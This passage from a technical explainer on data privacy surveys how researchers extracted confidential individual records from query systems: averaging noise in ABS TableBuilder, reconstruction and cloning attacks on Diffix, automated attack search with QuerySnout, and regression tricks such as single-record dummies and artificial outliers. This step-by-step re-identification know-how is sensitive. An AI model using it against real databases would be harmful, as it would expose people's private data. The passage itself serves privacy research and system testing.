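Asghar and Kaafar considered several ways to stop the averaging. The server could look for users who divide the same group in many ways, but an attacker can hide these queries among ordinary ones or divide the group into three parts instead of two. The server could limit the number of queries, but the limit would have to be very low, since 100 queries were enough to recover most counts in the simulation. Colluding users could also get around a per-user limit by splitting the queries among themselves, because the server gives them all the same errors.

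Another option is to report every total as the sum of its noisy cells, without adding a separate error. Dividing a group in different ways would then produce no new errors to average. However, a count of people over 50 would contain the combined error of every age from 51 upwards. TableBuilder perturbs totals separately to keep them accurate, but this also gives an attacker fresh noise to average. The commercial system Diffix attaches some of its noise to the conditions in a query, and part of that noise would remain after this averaging.

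Asghar and Kaafar recommend publishing the size of the errors and making the errors grow in proportion to √*t*, where *t* is the number of queries to withstand. Dinur and Nissim found the same rate for a limited attacker.

When the researchers reported the attack, the Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledged that it applied to TableBuilder. The Bureau told them it would cap each user's queries, restrict unregistered guests to highly aggregated data, and monitor the usage logs. Its public statement, *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019), was more dismissive and called recent claims by academics "incorrect and alarmist". It said that nobody could reconstruct the entire census database through TableBuilder because the tool does not contain it, and that the theoretical attacks ignored safeguards such as registration and the monitoring of usage patterns.

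The first point is correct, but it does not rebut Asghar and Kaafar's claim. They claimed only to recover exact counts, and said it was unclear how anyone could reconstruct the full database through such a restricted interface. The second point is stronger. Tens of thousands of queries that repeatedly divide the same groups should stand out in a log, at least if one account sends them. But a patient attacker who wants one count needs only a few hundred queries, which would be much harder to distinguish from research.

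The rules that make the attack possible are still in place. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021) explains that TableBuilder perturbs every non-zero cell, and that it calculates each true total and then perturbs it separately. It also says that users cannot combine certain variables in one table, and that some data sets, though not most census data, reject tables with too many small cells. The page gives no limit on the number of queries, though the Bureau may enforce one without publishing it. The Bureau's *2026 Census product guide* (2026) says that TableBuilder will also carry 2026 Census data from June 2027. The guide announces a table preview and a graph view, but no change to the noise.

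### What bounded noise guarantees

Differential privacy is a more general measure of this protection. Its strict definition rules out errors that have a fixed maximum size. If errors never exceed 2, an answer of 13 is possible when the true count is 11 but impossible when it is 10, so this answer would prove that the eleventh person is in the data. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows such cases by adding a small number δ to the strict version's limit on the probability of an output.

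For a single count of seven or more, Bailie and Chien calculated that TableBuilder has ε = 0.693 and δ = 0.04. For smaller counts, ε is 1.253 and δ is 0.53. A δ of 0.53 is a very weak guarantee, but they stress that it does not mean a 53% chance of identifying someone, since a user who sees a zero cannot tell whether the true count is zero.

Changing the shape of the noise can improve the guarantee for one count without making the typical error larger. If errors are equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3, their variance is 4 and δ is one in seven. Sadeghi and Chien's bell-shaped errors can have the same variance but occasionally reach 11. By their formula, δ then falls to about one in 20 million if ε is 2.6 or more. However, this doesn't prevent the noise from being averaged away, because averaging depends only on the variance.

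Bailie and Chien report that, over many queries, TableBuilder satisfies the definition of differential privacy only when δ is at least 1. Any system satisfies the definition at that δ, including one that publishes all its records, so the guarantee no longer protects privacy.

### Noise that grows with the number of queries

A server can maintain a privacy guarantee over many queries if it fixes a privacy budget in advance. The budget caps the total privacy loss, ε, from all answers, and the server must add enough noise to stay within it.

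The standard calculation uses the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error *z* is proportional to *e*^(−|*z*|/*b*). A larger scale *b* means larger errors. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so it shifts the distribution of the noisy answer by at most 1 and changes the density at any point by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*). For a single count, a scale of *b* = 1/ε is enough to keep this factor within *e*^ε.

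With *k* counts, one person may affect them all. If the errors are independent, the density of a whole list of answers is the product of the separate densities, so it can change by a factor of up to *e*^(*k*/*b*). To keep this within *e*^ε, the server needs

*b* = *k*/ε.

This is basic composition, under which the privacy losses from separate answers add up. The typical error is √2 × *b*, so with ε = 1 it is about 141 for 100 counts and 14,142 for 10,000 counts.

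Basic composition assumes that every answer reveals as much as it can and that all the answers point in the same direction. In practice, some errors make it look more likely that a person is in the data and others make it look less likely, so much of the evidence cancels out. Advanced composition accounts for this, with a small δ for the rare cases in which little cancels, so the noise only has to grow in proportion to √*k*.

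Dwork and colleagues give a version for errors drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They define ρ = *k*/(2σ²) and show that the answers together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

If ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, solving these equations gives σ ≈ 5.35√*k*. The typical errors compare as follows:

| Number of counts | Laplace noise, basic composition | Normal noise, advanced composition |
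|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 141 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 535 |

For up to 14 counts, basic composition needs less noise and gives the stronger guarantee. Beyond that, advanced composition needs less noise, and at 10,000 counts basic composition needs 26 times as much.

Noise on this scale makes averaging pointless. An attacker who uses all 100 counts to ask the same question can average the normally distributed errors down from 54 to 5.4, but a server set up for one count would have given that error in its only answer. With basic composition, the average has an error of 14, ten times the error of a single answer under the same budget.

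Reconstruction needs roughly as many answers as the server has records. With 10,000 people and about 10,000 queries, errors well below √*n* = 100 would let an attacker recover nearly the whole column. The normal noise for 10,000 counts is 535, which is safely above this threshold but only about 5% of the population. The Laplace noise is larger than the population, which would make the answers useless. For 100 counts, the normal noise of 54 is below 100, but 100 answers are far too few to determine 10,000 unrelated bits.

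In this case, both the threshold and the normal noise grow in proportion to √*n*, so their ratio stays the same for larger databases. Dwork and colleagues conclude that an agency that already wants to prevent reconstruction gives up essentially no extra accuracy by adopting differential privacy. That is true of how fast the noise grows, but a factor of five in the noise still matters to a researcher using the answers.

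TableBuilder's errors are far smaller. If a server added independent normal errors to 10,000 counts, each with a standard deviation of 2, the formula would give an ε of about 1,500. One person's record could change the probability of an output by a factor of *e*^1500, which is no protection.

### When the budget runs out

Suppose a server has a total budget of ε = 1 and uses 0.01 of it on each count. After 100 counts it has to stop answering new questions. It can still repeat old answers or do further calculations with them, since these reveal nothing more about the records. This resembles the final state of an auditing server, but here a refusal reveals nothing about the records, because the server decides when to stop from how much budget it has used, without looking at the data.

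As with auditing, one user can use up the privacy budget and leave nothing for the others. The agency could ration queries between users, or plan for many more queries and add more noise to each answer. Bailie and Chien point out that it cannot give trusted researchers more accurate answers outside the budget, because several noisy versions of the same count reveal more than one does. They also found little guidance on what a given ε means in real life. They describe choosing ε as a social problem, and say an agency would have to revisit its choice as public opinion changed.

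A server can answer more queries within its budget by using earlier answers to predict later ones. The best-known method is private multiplicative weights, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum published in 2010. The server keeps an estimate of how many people have each possible combination of attributes. It builds this estimate only from information it has already released, so computing answers from the estimate uses none of the budget. For each new query, the server noisily compares the estimate's answer with the true one. If they are close, it gives the estimate's answer and uses very little of the budget. If they are far apart, it uses more of the budget to produce a noisy version of the true answer, which it also uses to correct the estimate.

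In the eight-person firm, department, sex and the secret bit give eight combinations, and the server's initial estimate puts one person in each. If a user asks how many women have the condition, the estimate gives 2, which is correct, so the server returns it. If the user then asks how many people work in Sales, the estimate gives 4, but the true number is 5. If we ignore the noise, the server might multiply its four Sales counts by 1.5 and then scale all eight counts so that they add up to 8 again. This puts 4.8 people in Sales and 3.2 in Legal, and later answers about either department will be closer to the truth. Each correction improves the estimate, so the server needs only a limited number of them, however many questions users ask.

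Dwork and colleagues give a rough formula for how many queries such methods can answer. If each record has *d* yes-or-no attributes and the error is a fraction α of the *n* records, the number is about 2^(α²*n*/√*d*). With a million people, 25 attributes and errors of 2%, this is 2⁸⁰, or more than 10²⁴ queries, compared with about 14 million for independent normal noise. With errors of 1%, it is only 2²⁰, or about a million queries, compared with 3.5 million for independent noise. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures show only how steeply the number of queries depends on the error. They are consistent with the reconstruction results, because an error of 1% is 10,000 people, ten times √*n*.

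The estimate also takes a lot of computation to maintain. With 25 yes-or-no attributes it has about 34 million entries, and each extra attribute doubles that number, so a census with dozens of detailed variables would need a simpler approximation.

### What noise costs analysts

TableBuilder's typical error of 2 is 0.2% of a count of 1,000 but 20% of a count of 10. Errors also accumulate when a researcher adds cells together. The sum of 50 cells has a typical error of about 14, whereas a total requested directly has a typical error of about 2. The Bureau therefore advises users to build totals inside TableBuilder.

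Cell-key noise adds less error than some alternatives. The Office for National Statistics compared it with a rule that suppresses counts below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five. On a table of sex, age, country of birth, religion and region, the rule changed over 80% of the counts and added about ten times as much total error as the noise alone. Combining the noise with suppression of counts below ten also raised the error sharply. Agencies may still prefer to suppress small counts because they can appear to reveal individuals. In a test of the planned UK census outputs, people who tried to identify individuals were on average 74% confident in their claims, even though they knew the data contained noise.

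Suppression does more harm than random errors when researchers study small areas, because its errors are all in the same direction. Suppose 100 neighbourhoods each have two residents from a minority group, and the server reports zero for all of them. The neighbourhood counts add up to zero, although a query about the whole city would return a number close to 200. Cameron describes a study of hospital admissions for foot problems among Indigenous people in Perth. Some areas had patients but, according to TableBuilder, no Indigenous residents in the relevant age group, so the researchers could not calculate a rate there. Researchers who mapped commuting in Sydney found that missing small counts distorted the structure of the network. Until the 2016 Census, the Bureau adjusted the counts for small areas to agree with the totals for larger ones, but it then dropped this step.

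Cameron's remedy is a statistical model that treats the true counts as unknown and explicitly includes the noise and suppression. It searches for sets of true counts that could plausibly have produced the published ones, and requires the counts for small areas to add up to those for the larger areas that contain them. For Perth, the model jointly fitted counts of household types in 27,112 small blocks, 4,822 neighbourhoods and 185 larger districts. It gives a range for each count and the probability that a published zero is a true zero.

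The accuracy of these ranges depends on the assumptions about the noise. The Bureau has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce its method exactly, so Cameron assumed a typical error of 2 and a simplified form of suppression. Publishing the full error distribution would let researchers correct for the errors properly. It would do little to help an attacker, who can already estimate the size of the errors and can average them away without knowing their distribution.

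## Reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial query system

Diffix answers queries about a confidential database, adding small errors to the answers, and sets no privacy budget or limit on the number of queries. The startup Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems developed it and published the first version in 2017. The reconstruction results imply that such a server cannot protect its data if users can ask about enough arbitrary sets of people, so Diffix had to stop users from forming those queries. Researchers found ways to form them anyway, and after each attack the developers restricted the query language further.

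Aircloak sold Diffix as a way to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and said that the French data protection authority had judged Diffix's output anonymous by that standard. Under the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a company can argue that a purely theoretical attack does not count. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, set out to weaken this argument by reconstructing data from a real product.

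### Noise for every condition

Diffix sat between the analyst and the database. Analysts wrote queries in a restricted form of SQL, the standard database query language. They could join conditions with "and" but not "or", and could use only some mathematical functions. A typical query counted the loans that had status C and belonged to clients numbered 2000 to 3000.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, describe how the system calculated its errors. For each condition in a query, Diffix added two random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1:

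- The **static noise** depended on the wording of the condition and a secret key, so a given condition always contributed the same amount.
- The **dynamic noise** also depended on which people the whole query covered.

The noise added to a query with *h* conditions therefore had a variance of 2*h*. With three conditions, the typical error was √6, or about 2.4. Both kinds of noise were sticky. Diffix also suppressed every count of 2 or less, and any other count below a threshold that varied randomly around 4.

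Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* why adding noise for each condition seemed to rule out the random subsets that a reconstruction attack needs. The obvious way to ask about a random half of 100 clients is to list about 50 client numbers, and Diffix added a layer of noise for each number. Fifty independent layers with a standard deviation of 1 have a combined standard deviation of about 7, which is close to the √*n* = 10 at which reconstruction starts to fail. Listing half of a larger group would add more layers, so the noise would grow in proportion to √*n*.

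### Arithmetic in place of random choice

This defence assumed that an attacker would need a long query to describe a haphazard set of people, but Cohen and Nissim found a short one. One of their conditions multiplied each client number by 2, raised the result to the power 0.7, and selected the client if the third digit after the decimal point was less than 5. The query therefore includes client 2048, whose result is 337.794, but not client 2049, whose result is 337.909.

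The digits follow no obvious pattern, but the attacker can do the same arithmetic independently and work out exactly whom each query covers. The attacker gets a new subset each time by changing the multiplier, the power, the digit and the test applied to the digit. Cohen and Nissim used 25 prime numbers, 14 powers, five digit positions and two tests, which gave 25 × 14 × 5 × 2 = 3,500 queries.

The attackers took part in a bounty programme that Aircloak held from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000. They targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status, such as C. To keep the number of queries down, they attacked one range of client numbers at a time. Diffix added errors with a standard deviation of 4 to the answers. They then used the linear program that minimises the total absolute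 error.

Cohen and Nissim recovered all four ranges perfectly, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. For groups of these sizes, √*n* is between about 8.5 and 12, so the noise was well below the level that protects against reconstruction.

The perfect scores come from a later reanalysis of the answers. During the programme, the attackers' linear program also limited every error to five standard deviations. That version scored 100% on the first two ranges, 95.4% on the third and 75.4% on the fourth. The fourth range had client numbers above 10,000, and some of the queries needed more decimal precision than Diffix seemed to support. This made some answers badly wrong, and the limit on errors forced the program to fit them anyway. When the attackers dropped the queries with the highest powers and kept 2,000, accuracy on that range rose to 100%. Removing the limit also fixed the problem,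 with no need to discard queries, which fits the earlier theoretical result that this method can tolerate some very wrong answers.

Cohen and Nissim also simulated the attack to see how many queries it needed. With 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. They then fixed the number of queries at 2,550 and increased the noise. Accuracy fell below 99% at a standard deviation of 5 and below 95% at 7. A personal laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds.

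They also simulated an attack to recover client numbers, since an outsider might not have a list of them. The range they used had 100 possible numbers, 12 of which belonged to real clients. The attack found 11 of the 12 and did not wrongly identify any others. They had chosen an unusually crowded range by looking at the exact data, although they thought an attacker could find one by querying Diffix.

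### Using the noise as evidence

Gadotti and colleagues attacked one person at a time, and the dynamic noise itself gave them the answer. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in a certain postal district, and the attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks two questions:

1. How many people in the district do not have HIV?
2. How many people in the district who are not 37 do not have HIV?

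If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him, so both cover the same people. The conditions that appear in both queries then contribute identical noise, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the noise for "not 37" is left, with a variance of 2. If Bob does not have HIV, only the first query counts him, so the true counts differ by 1 and the dynamic noise no longer cancels.

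With *k* known attributes, the variance of the difference is 2 in the first case and 2*k* + 2 in the second. For five attributes, the standard deviations are about 1.4 and 3.5. A difference of 6 would therefore be strong evidence that Bob does not have HIV. Diffix adds noise for each extra condition to hinder attackers, but this noise makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

One difference is rarely conclusive, so the attacker repeats the test with a different attribute left out each time, and also asks about people who do have HIV. This gives 2*k* differences from 4*k* queries. With five attributes, the attack was 92.6% accurate on artificial data designed to suit it. On four more realistic data sets, it was right for only 64% to 69% of the people it could single out, compared with 50% for guessing. Detailed conditions often matched so few people that Diffix suppressed the answers.

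Diffix's designers acknowledged the attack but said that real data rarely met its requirements. Gadotti and colleagues then developed a stronger version, which they called a cloning attack. Each condition it adds to a query changes the noise but not who is counted. For example, a query about people in one postal district can also require that they do not live in another.

If Bob has HIV, the extra conditions add the same noise to both queries in a pair, so the difference between the answers barely changes from pair to pair. If he does not, the two queries cover different people and the difference fluctuates. The attacker sends ten pairs and checks how much the differences vary. The attacker also uses another query to test whether Bob's known attributes are likely to single him out. If they are not, or if Diffix suppresses the answers, the attacker tries a different combination.

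The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Diffix's published mechanism. Across the four data sets, the attack classed nearly everyone as vulnerable and inferred the secret correctly for 91.3% to 97.1% of them. On one set of US census records, it used a median of 304 queries per person. A shorter version never needed more than 32 queries and was 91.7% accurate, but it could attack only 55.4% of people. A cap on queries would therefore have to be very low to stop the attack. Unlike a full reconstruction, the attack does not need more queries when the database is larger.

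The attack also worked equally well after the researchers replaced the secret column with coin tosses. A random column has no general pattern that anyone could use to guess its values, so the attack was extracting facts about individuals.

Apostolos Pyrgelis and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether a person whose movements they already knew was in a location database behind Diffix. Gadotti and colleagues report that it detected 50 of 62 people who were in the database, using about 32,000 queries per person.

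### Patches to the query language

After Cohen and Nissim's attack, Aircloak labelled columns such as the client number "isolating", because most values in such a column belong to only one person each. Diffix then blocked the use of mathematical functions on those columns.

Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this in a second bounty programme in 2020. They attacked a table of taxi rides that recorded the latitude of each pickup to six decimal places. Few latitudes in the table were unique, partly because many rows contained zero, so Diffix did not label the column as isolating. But the attackers selected rides of a few particular distances, which left about 450 rides, each with a different latitude. They then used the digits of the latitude as Cohen and Nissim had used the client number.

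The attackers worked out with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by cash or card. By asking for sums instead of counts, they also recovered the exact number of passengers on more than 75% of rides. They recovered social security numbers by asking for the sum of the first digits, then the sum of the second digits, and so on, and about 90% of the complete numbers were correct.

Aircloak responded by forbidding arithmetic inside rounding functions, which both attacks had used to test a digit. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* praises the company for inviting such attacks but warns that the cycle of attack and repair may never end. The patch blocks one way of turning data into random-looking subsets, but an attacker might find another.

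### Diffix Elm

The developers eventually removed most of the query language. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that can only count records in groups. An analyst can request a table of counts by age and sex, and merge ages into ten-year bands, but cannot filter records with a condition. Twenty known attacks on earlier versions can't run. Trackers, for example, need "or", and Cohen and Nissim's attack needs arithmetic.

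Elm still adds sticky noise, but only in two layers, however many columns the analyst chooses. At the lowest setting, the layers' combined standard deviation is 1.5, much less than the 4 that Cohen and Nissim overcame. Elm therefore relies mainly on its narrow query language to prevent reconstruction.

Even with so few kinds of query, an analyst could still learn about a person by subtracting one table from another. Suppose a computer science department has only one woman. An analyst requests a table by department, sex and job title, and Elm suppresses the woman's row. The analyst then requests the same table without the sex column. The count for her job title goes up by one and its noise changes more than the noise in the other rows, which might reveal her title. Elm looks for this situation and adds her to the men's row for the same title in the first table, so that the two counts match.

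The number of people who need this protection depends on the data. The designers found that the conditions for such an attack held for only 70 of 3.8 million people in a census data set, but for 5,236 of 12,995 drivers in a taxi data set. Each driver had made many trips, any of which could distinguish that driver from the others.

Elm has two modes. One is for untrusted analysts, and the other gives trusted analysts more ways of grouping data, on the assumption that they will not attack it deliberately. The designers tested both with a measure called precision improvement,

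(*P* − *B*) / (1 − *B*),

where *P* is the share of an attacker's predictions that are correct and *B* is the share that would be correct from general statistics alone. They call anonymity "very strong" if this is below 0.5, or if an attacker can make highly reliable predictions for no more than one person in 100,000. For a rare condition, a score of 0.5 means that about half of the predictions are right. But if half of all people have the condition, an attacker can be right almost 75% of the time and still score below 0.5.

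In one test, the attacker tried to reconstruct a secret column using long random identifiers, such as account codes. Elm lets analysts group people by part of a text value, and different parts of a random code produce different random groups. Untrusted analysts can use only the beginning of the code, which gives them few distinct groupings. Even when the attacker knew half of the secret values beforehand, the score never exceeded 0.2.

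Trusted analysts can use any part of the code, and some of the attacks available to them were very effective. In a test with 200 people and the lowest noise setting, the score reached 0.5 once the identifiers contained about 90 random bits, slightly fewer than the designers estimate a common type of computer-generated identifier contains. The designers consider it virtually impossible for an honest analyst to run the necessary queries by accident. This is a fair defence of the trusted mode for its intended users, but it depends on the organisation trusting the right people.

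A second test resembled the census reconstruction. The attacker requested counts for every combination of columns and searched for a table that fitted them. The average score stayed below 0.5, although individual runs ranged from perfect reconstruction to worse than guessing. The designers say that an attacker cannot tell which runs succeeded, but that they did not try hard to find a way, so this result is weaker evidence than the first. They used tiny tables, with three to five columns, because the search takes much longer for larger ones.

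### Practical protection or a proof

Francis and colleagues, who designed Diffix, argue that an agency should judge a system by the attacks people could realistically carry out. Many attacks require the attacker to know a great deal already. For example, an attacker might have to know exactly how many people other than the victim have a condition. The designers think attackers very rarely know this much, and they point out that reports of malicious re-identification are rare too. They believe that using a privacy budget to protect against such unlikely attackers makes data much less useful.

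The designers also argue that differential privacy does not remove the need for practical tests. Researchers have found ways to extract information from several differentially private systems through software flaws, and agencies sometimes choose very large privacy budgets. They cite a planned value of about ε = 20 for the US census, which would allow one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million.

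However, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence. An attacker who uses only permitted queries has no reason to announce what they have learned, and the victim has no way to notice. Cohen and Nissim's attack also shows that a defence can look sound until someone thinks of a different way to write a query. The designers accept that they cannot guarantee they have found every attack. They think it unlikely that anyone else knows of an attack they have missed, but somewhat more likely that undiscovered attacks exist.

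Gadotti and colleagues take a position between the two. They think a system without a mathematical guarantee can still be useful if its operator adds other protections. These include identifying users, looking for suspicious sequences of queries, charging for each query or delaying the answers, and limiting what queries can express. But as with TableBuilder, an attacker could hide the suspicious queries among ordinary ones.

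Elm is simpler than earlier versions of Diffix, which makes it easier to check. The designers partly blame the earlier versions' complexity for Diffix's failure to become widely used, and they admit that the old restrictions had already made Diffix hard for analysts to work with. Elm is more secure partly because it no longer allows many of the queries that the original Diffix was meant to answer safely.

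### Searching for attacks automatically

Finding these attacks by hand can take experts months, so a system may seem safe only because few people have examined it. Creţu, Cully and colleagues (2022) automated the search in *QuerySnout*. Their program needs a copy of the query system's software, some attributes of the target person, and data similar to the hidden database, but it does not need a description of how the system adds noise.

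The program looks for a list of 100 queries that together reveal the target's secret bit. Each query can require the target's value for an attribute, exclude it, or ignore the attribute. With six attributes, this gives 3⁶ = 729 queries but about 10¹³¹ possible lists of 100. QuerySnout searches them by a process modelled on evolution:

1. It creates thousands of practice databases that contain the target, with the secret bit set at random, and puts each behind its own copy of the query system.
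2. It starts with 100 random lists of queries and sends each list to all the practice databases.
3. For each list, it trains a logistic regression to predict the secret bit from the answers. The accuracy of the predictions is the list's score.
4. It keeps the best lists and makes altered copies of the high scorers, in which it duplicates some queries and changes some conditions. It then scores the new lists, and repeats this for up to 200 generations.

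The attacker sends only the winning list to the real system. Creţu and colleagues tested QuerySnout on Diffix Birch, an early version, with secret bits equally likely to be 0 or 1. They compared it with Gadotti and colleagues' first attack. They also gave QuerySnout the whole database except the target's bit, an advantage that is harder to obtain.

| Data set | Manual attack | QuerySnout | QuerySnout, knowing everything else |
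|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 76.3% | 77.8% | 90.2% |
| Census (US survey) | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Insurance | 73.0% | 80.1% | 91.6% |

On the first two data sets, the automated attack was about as accurate as the manual one. It did much better on the insurance data, where the database was smaller and Diffix suppressed more answers. Even with ten queries, it was 69.3% accurate on the Adult data. It also beat or matched the manual attacks on a simplified version of TableBuilder.

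The comparison leaves out the stronger cloning attack, which uses extra conditions that QuerySnout could not write. The researchers examined the winning lists and found that pairs of queries like the ones about Bob accounted for at least 97% of the accuracy. The program had rediscovered a known weakness and learned to exploit it more thoroughly. This is useful for testing a new system, but it does not show that the program can find a new kind of attack.

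Creţu and colleagues also tried QuerySnout on a server with a privacy budget, ε. In the best possible attack on that server, the attacker uses the whole budget on one count that is 1 if the target has the secret attribute and 0 otherwise, then guesses that the target has the attribute if the noisy answer is above one half. With Laplace noise, the guess is wrong with probability ½*e*^(−ε/2), so the attacker is right about 70% of the time when ε = 1, 96% when ε = 5 and 99.7% when ε = 10. Using similar data for practice, QuerySnout came close to these limits for the two larger budgets, but reached only about 63% to 64% when ε = 1.

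These figures support the Diffix designers' complaint about large budgets, since attacks revealed secrets more reliably from a server with ε = 10 than from Diffix Birch. But the budget limits how well any attack on the ε = 10 server can do, whereas the Diffix figures are only the best results anyone had achieved in that test.

QuerySnout is slow because it scores 100 lists of queries in every generation. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) keeps only one list. In each round, it retains the queries that the logistic regression weights most heavily and replaces the others with random ones. It needs 25 times as many rounds, but each is 450 times faster, so the whole search is 18 times faster. This lets a developer test many more people, some of whom may be much more exposed than others.

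The extra speed also let the researchers search a larger part of Diffix's query language. QueryCheetah starts with the simple conditions that QuerySnout used, then adds ranges and lists of values in stages, building on the best attack from each stage. With these additions, there are about 10⁷⁵² possible lists of 100 queries.

By then, Diffix had several more patches, including one that changed how it calculated its dynamic noise. The Dogwood version rejected conditions that excluded a value, or selected from a list of values, if at least 80% of the values in that column belonged to a single person. It also rejected them unless each value was among the 200 most common in its column and shared by at least ten people. These rules would still allow many of the queries used in the earlier attacks. A condition such as "age is not 37" would usually pass, because many people are 37.

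Stevanoski and colleagues report that QueryCheetah found ways around the patches and weaknesses in parts of the query language that earlier attacks had not used. A developer can therefore rerun the search after each patch to look for workarounds before an outsider finds them. The researchers did not attack Elm, because every known attack of this type on Diffix needs queries with conditions, which Elm removed. In their view, this removal drastically reduced Diffix's usefulness as a general analysis tool.

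## Attacks on remote regression servers

Diffix Elm can only count, but many researchers need regressions. A linear regression predicts an outcome *y* from one or more predictors, using a formula such as

ŷ = *a* + *bx*.

The constant *a* and the coefficient *b* minimise the sum of the squared errors. The value ŷ that the formula gives for a record is its fitted value, and the error *y* − ŷ is its residual. A user who can choose the predictors can often make the coefficients depend on a single record, even though they summarise the whole data set and look less revealing than a count of three people.

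### Results with a line for every record

Researchers use residuals to check whether they chose a suitable formula. But a server that returns both the residuals and the fitted values reveals the whole outcome column, because *y* is their sum. If the outcome is a yes-or-no variable, the residuals alone reveal it. A logistic regression gives each record a fitted probability between 0 and 1, so the residual is positive if the outcome is 1 and negative if it is 0.

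Gomatam and colleagues suggest that the server release simulated residuals and predictor values that imitate the patterns in the real ones. *Remote Access* (Ronning, Bleninger and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler version that draws the residuals from a smoothed copy of their overall distribution. This protects the real values but also removes any relationship between the residuals and the predictors, which is usually what the researcher wants to check.

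Drechsler, Ronning and Bleninger (2014), in *Disclosure Risk from Factor Scores*, found a similar problem in factor analysis, which summarises many columns by a few underlying factors. Researchers mainly want the loadings, which measure how strongly each column is related to each factor, but the output usually also includes every record's score on every factor. If one column is almost unrelated to the others, one factor can be nearly identical to that column, and its scores then reproduce the column's hidden data.

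In an earlier paper with the same title, Ronning and Bleninger (2011) tested this on 12,814 German establishments from the 2007 IAB Establishment Panel, a survey of employers. To recover each establishment's turnover, they put the logarithm of turnover into a factor analysis with seven columns nearly unrelated to it, such as job vacancies and wage subsidies, and asked for four factors. The third factor had a loading of 0.987 on turnover. Its scores gave the turnover of almost every establishment with a typical error of about 0.2%.

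The scores had no names attached, so an attacker would still have to work out which establishment each one belonged to. Ronning and Bleninger say a serious researcher would have rejected this model at once, because three of the columns were only weakly related to any factor. But an automated server may not detect this. Drechsler and colleagues recommend that servers always withhold results for individual records.

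### A predictor that is true for one record

Even if the server withholds fitted values, the attacker can calculate them from the coefficients. The simplest attack uses a dummy variable, which is 1 for records that meet a condition and 0 for all others.

In the eight-person firm, suppose a user regresses the secret bit on a dummy for "woman in Legal". Three of the other seven employees have the condition, so the server returns a constant of 3/7 and a coefficient of 4/7 on the dummy. Their sum is 1, which is the woman's secret bit.

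The attack works because of a general property of least squares. If you multiply each residual by the record's value of any predictor and add up the results, the total is zero. (Otherwise, a small change to that predictor's coefficient would reduce the squared errors.) For a dummy *D*, this means

Σ *D*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ) = 0.

If *D* is 1 only for record *m*, the sum has a single term, so *y*ₘ = ŷₘ. This holds whatever other predictors are in the regression. An attacker can therefore hide the dummy among ordinary predictors, as long as they know the target's values for those predictors and can calculate ŷₘ.

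If the dummy covers several records, only the average of their fitted values has to match the average of their true values. The attacker can check whether the dummy covers just one record by asking for its mean, which would then be 1/*n*, where *n* is the total number of records.

Honest users can cause the same disclosure by accident if one of their categories contains a single record. Vogel (2011), in *Enthüllungsrisiko beim Remote Access*, points out that a server has to check every variable, not just count the records in the regression as a whole.

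Requiring a minimum number of records per dummy does not solve the problem either, because differencing attacks work with regressions as well as tables. Gomatam and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that the target has a unique value *x*ₘ of some predictor. The attacker runs one regression with a dummy for everyone at or below *x*ₘ, and another with a dummy for everyone at or below a slightly lower value. Each regression gives the average outcome for a large group. The attacker multiplies each average by the size of its group and subtracts one total from the other to get the target's outcome.

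### An artificial outlier

Gomatam and colleagues describe another attack that needs no dummy. The attacker transforms a predictor *x* into

*z* = 1/(|*x* − *x*ₘ| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number. Suppose *x* is a firm's number of employees and ε is 0.0001. The target firm then has a *z* of 10,000, while every firm with a different number of employees has a *z* below 1. The regression line has to pass near a cluster of points on the left and a single point very far to the right. It can go almost exactly through the single point without fitting the others much worse.

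A record's leverage measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, and the leverage of record *m* is the weight that its own outcome has in its fitted value. With one predictor, it equals

*h*ₘₘ = 1/*n* + (*z*ₘ − z̄)² / Σ(*z*ᵢ − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the mean of *z*. As *z*ₘ grows, the second term approaches 1 − 1/*n*, so the leverage approaches 1. The weights on all the other outcomes approach zero, and ŷₘ becomes almost equal to *y*ₘ.

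A rule about small categories does not catch this attack, because *z* is a continuous variable. Other transformations also work. For example, if the target has an unusually large *x*, the attacker can use *e*ˣ.

### How many German establishments were exposed

Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011), in *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, tried both attacks on the German establishment data. The attacker knew how many people an establishment employed and wanted to learn its turnover. In some tests the attacker knew the exact number of employees. In others, the attacker knew it only to within 2.5%, but could also know the establishment's federal state, legal form and sector. The table shows the share of establishments that these details picked out uniquely, as Ronning and colleagues report:

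| Establishments | Exact size | Size within 2.5% | Plus state | Plus legal form | Plus sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,814 | 3.4% | 0.09% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 65.8% |
| Largest 1,282 | 33.5% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 35.2% | 89.5% |
| Largest 129 | 96.9% | 8.5% | 68.2% | 80.6% | 95.3% |
| Largest 13 | 100% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

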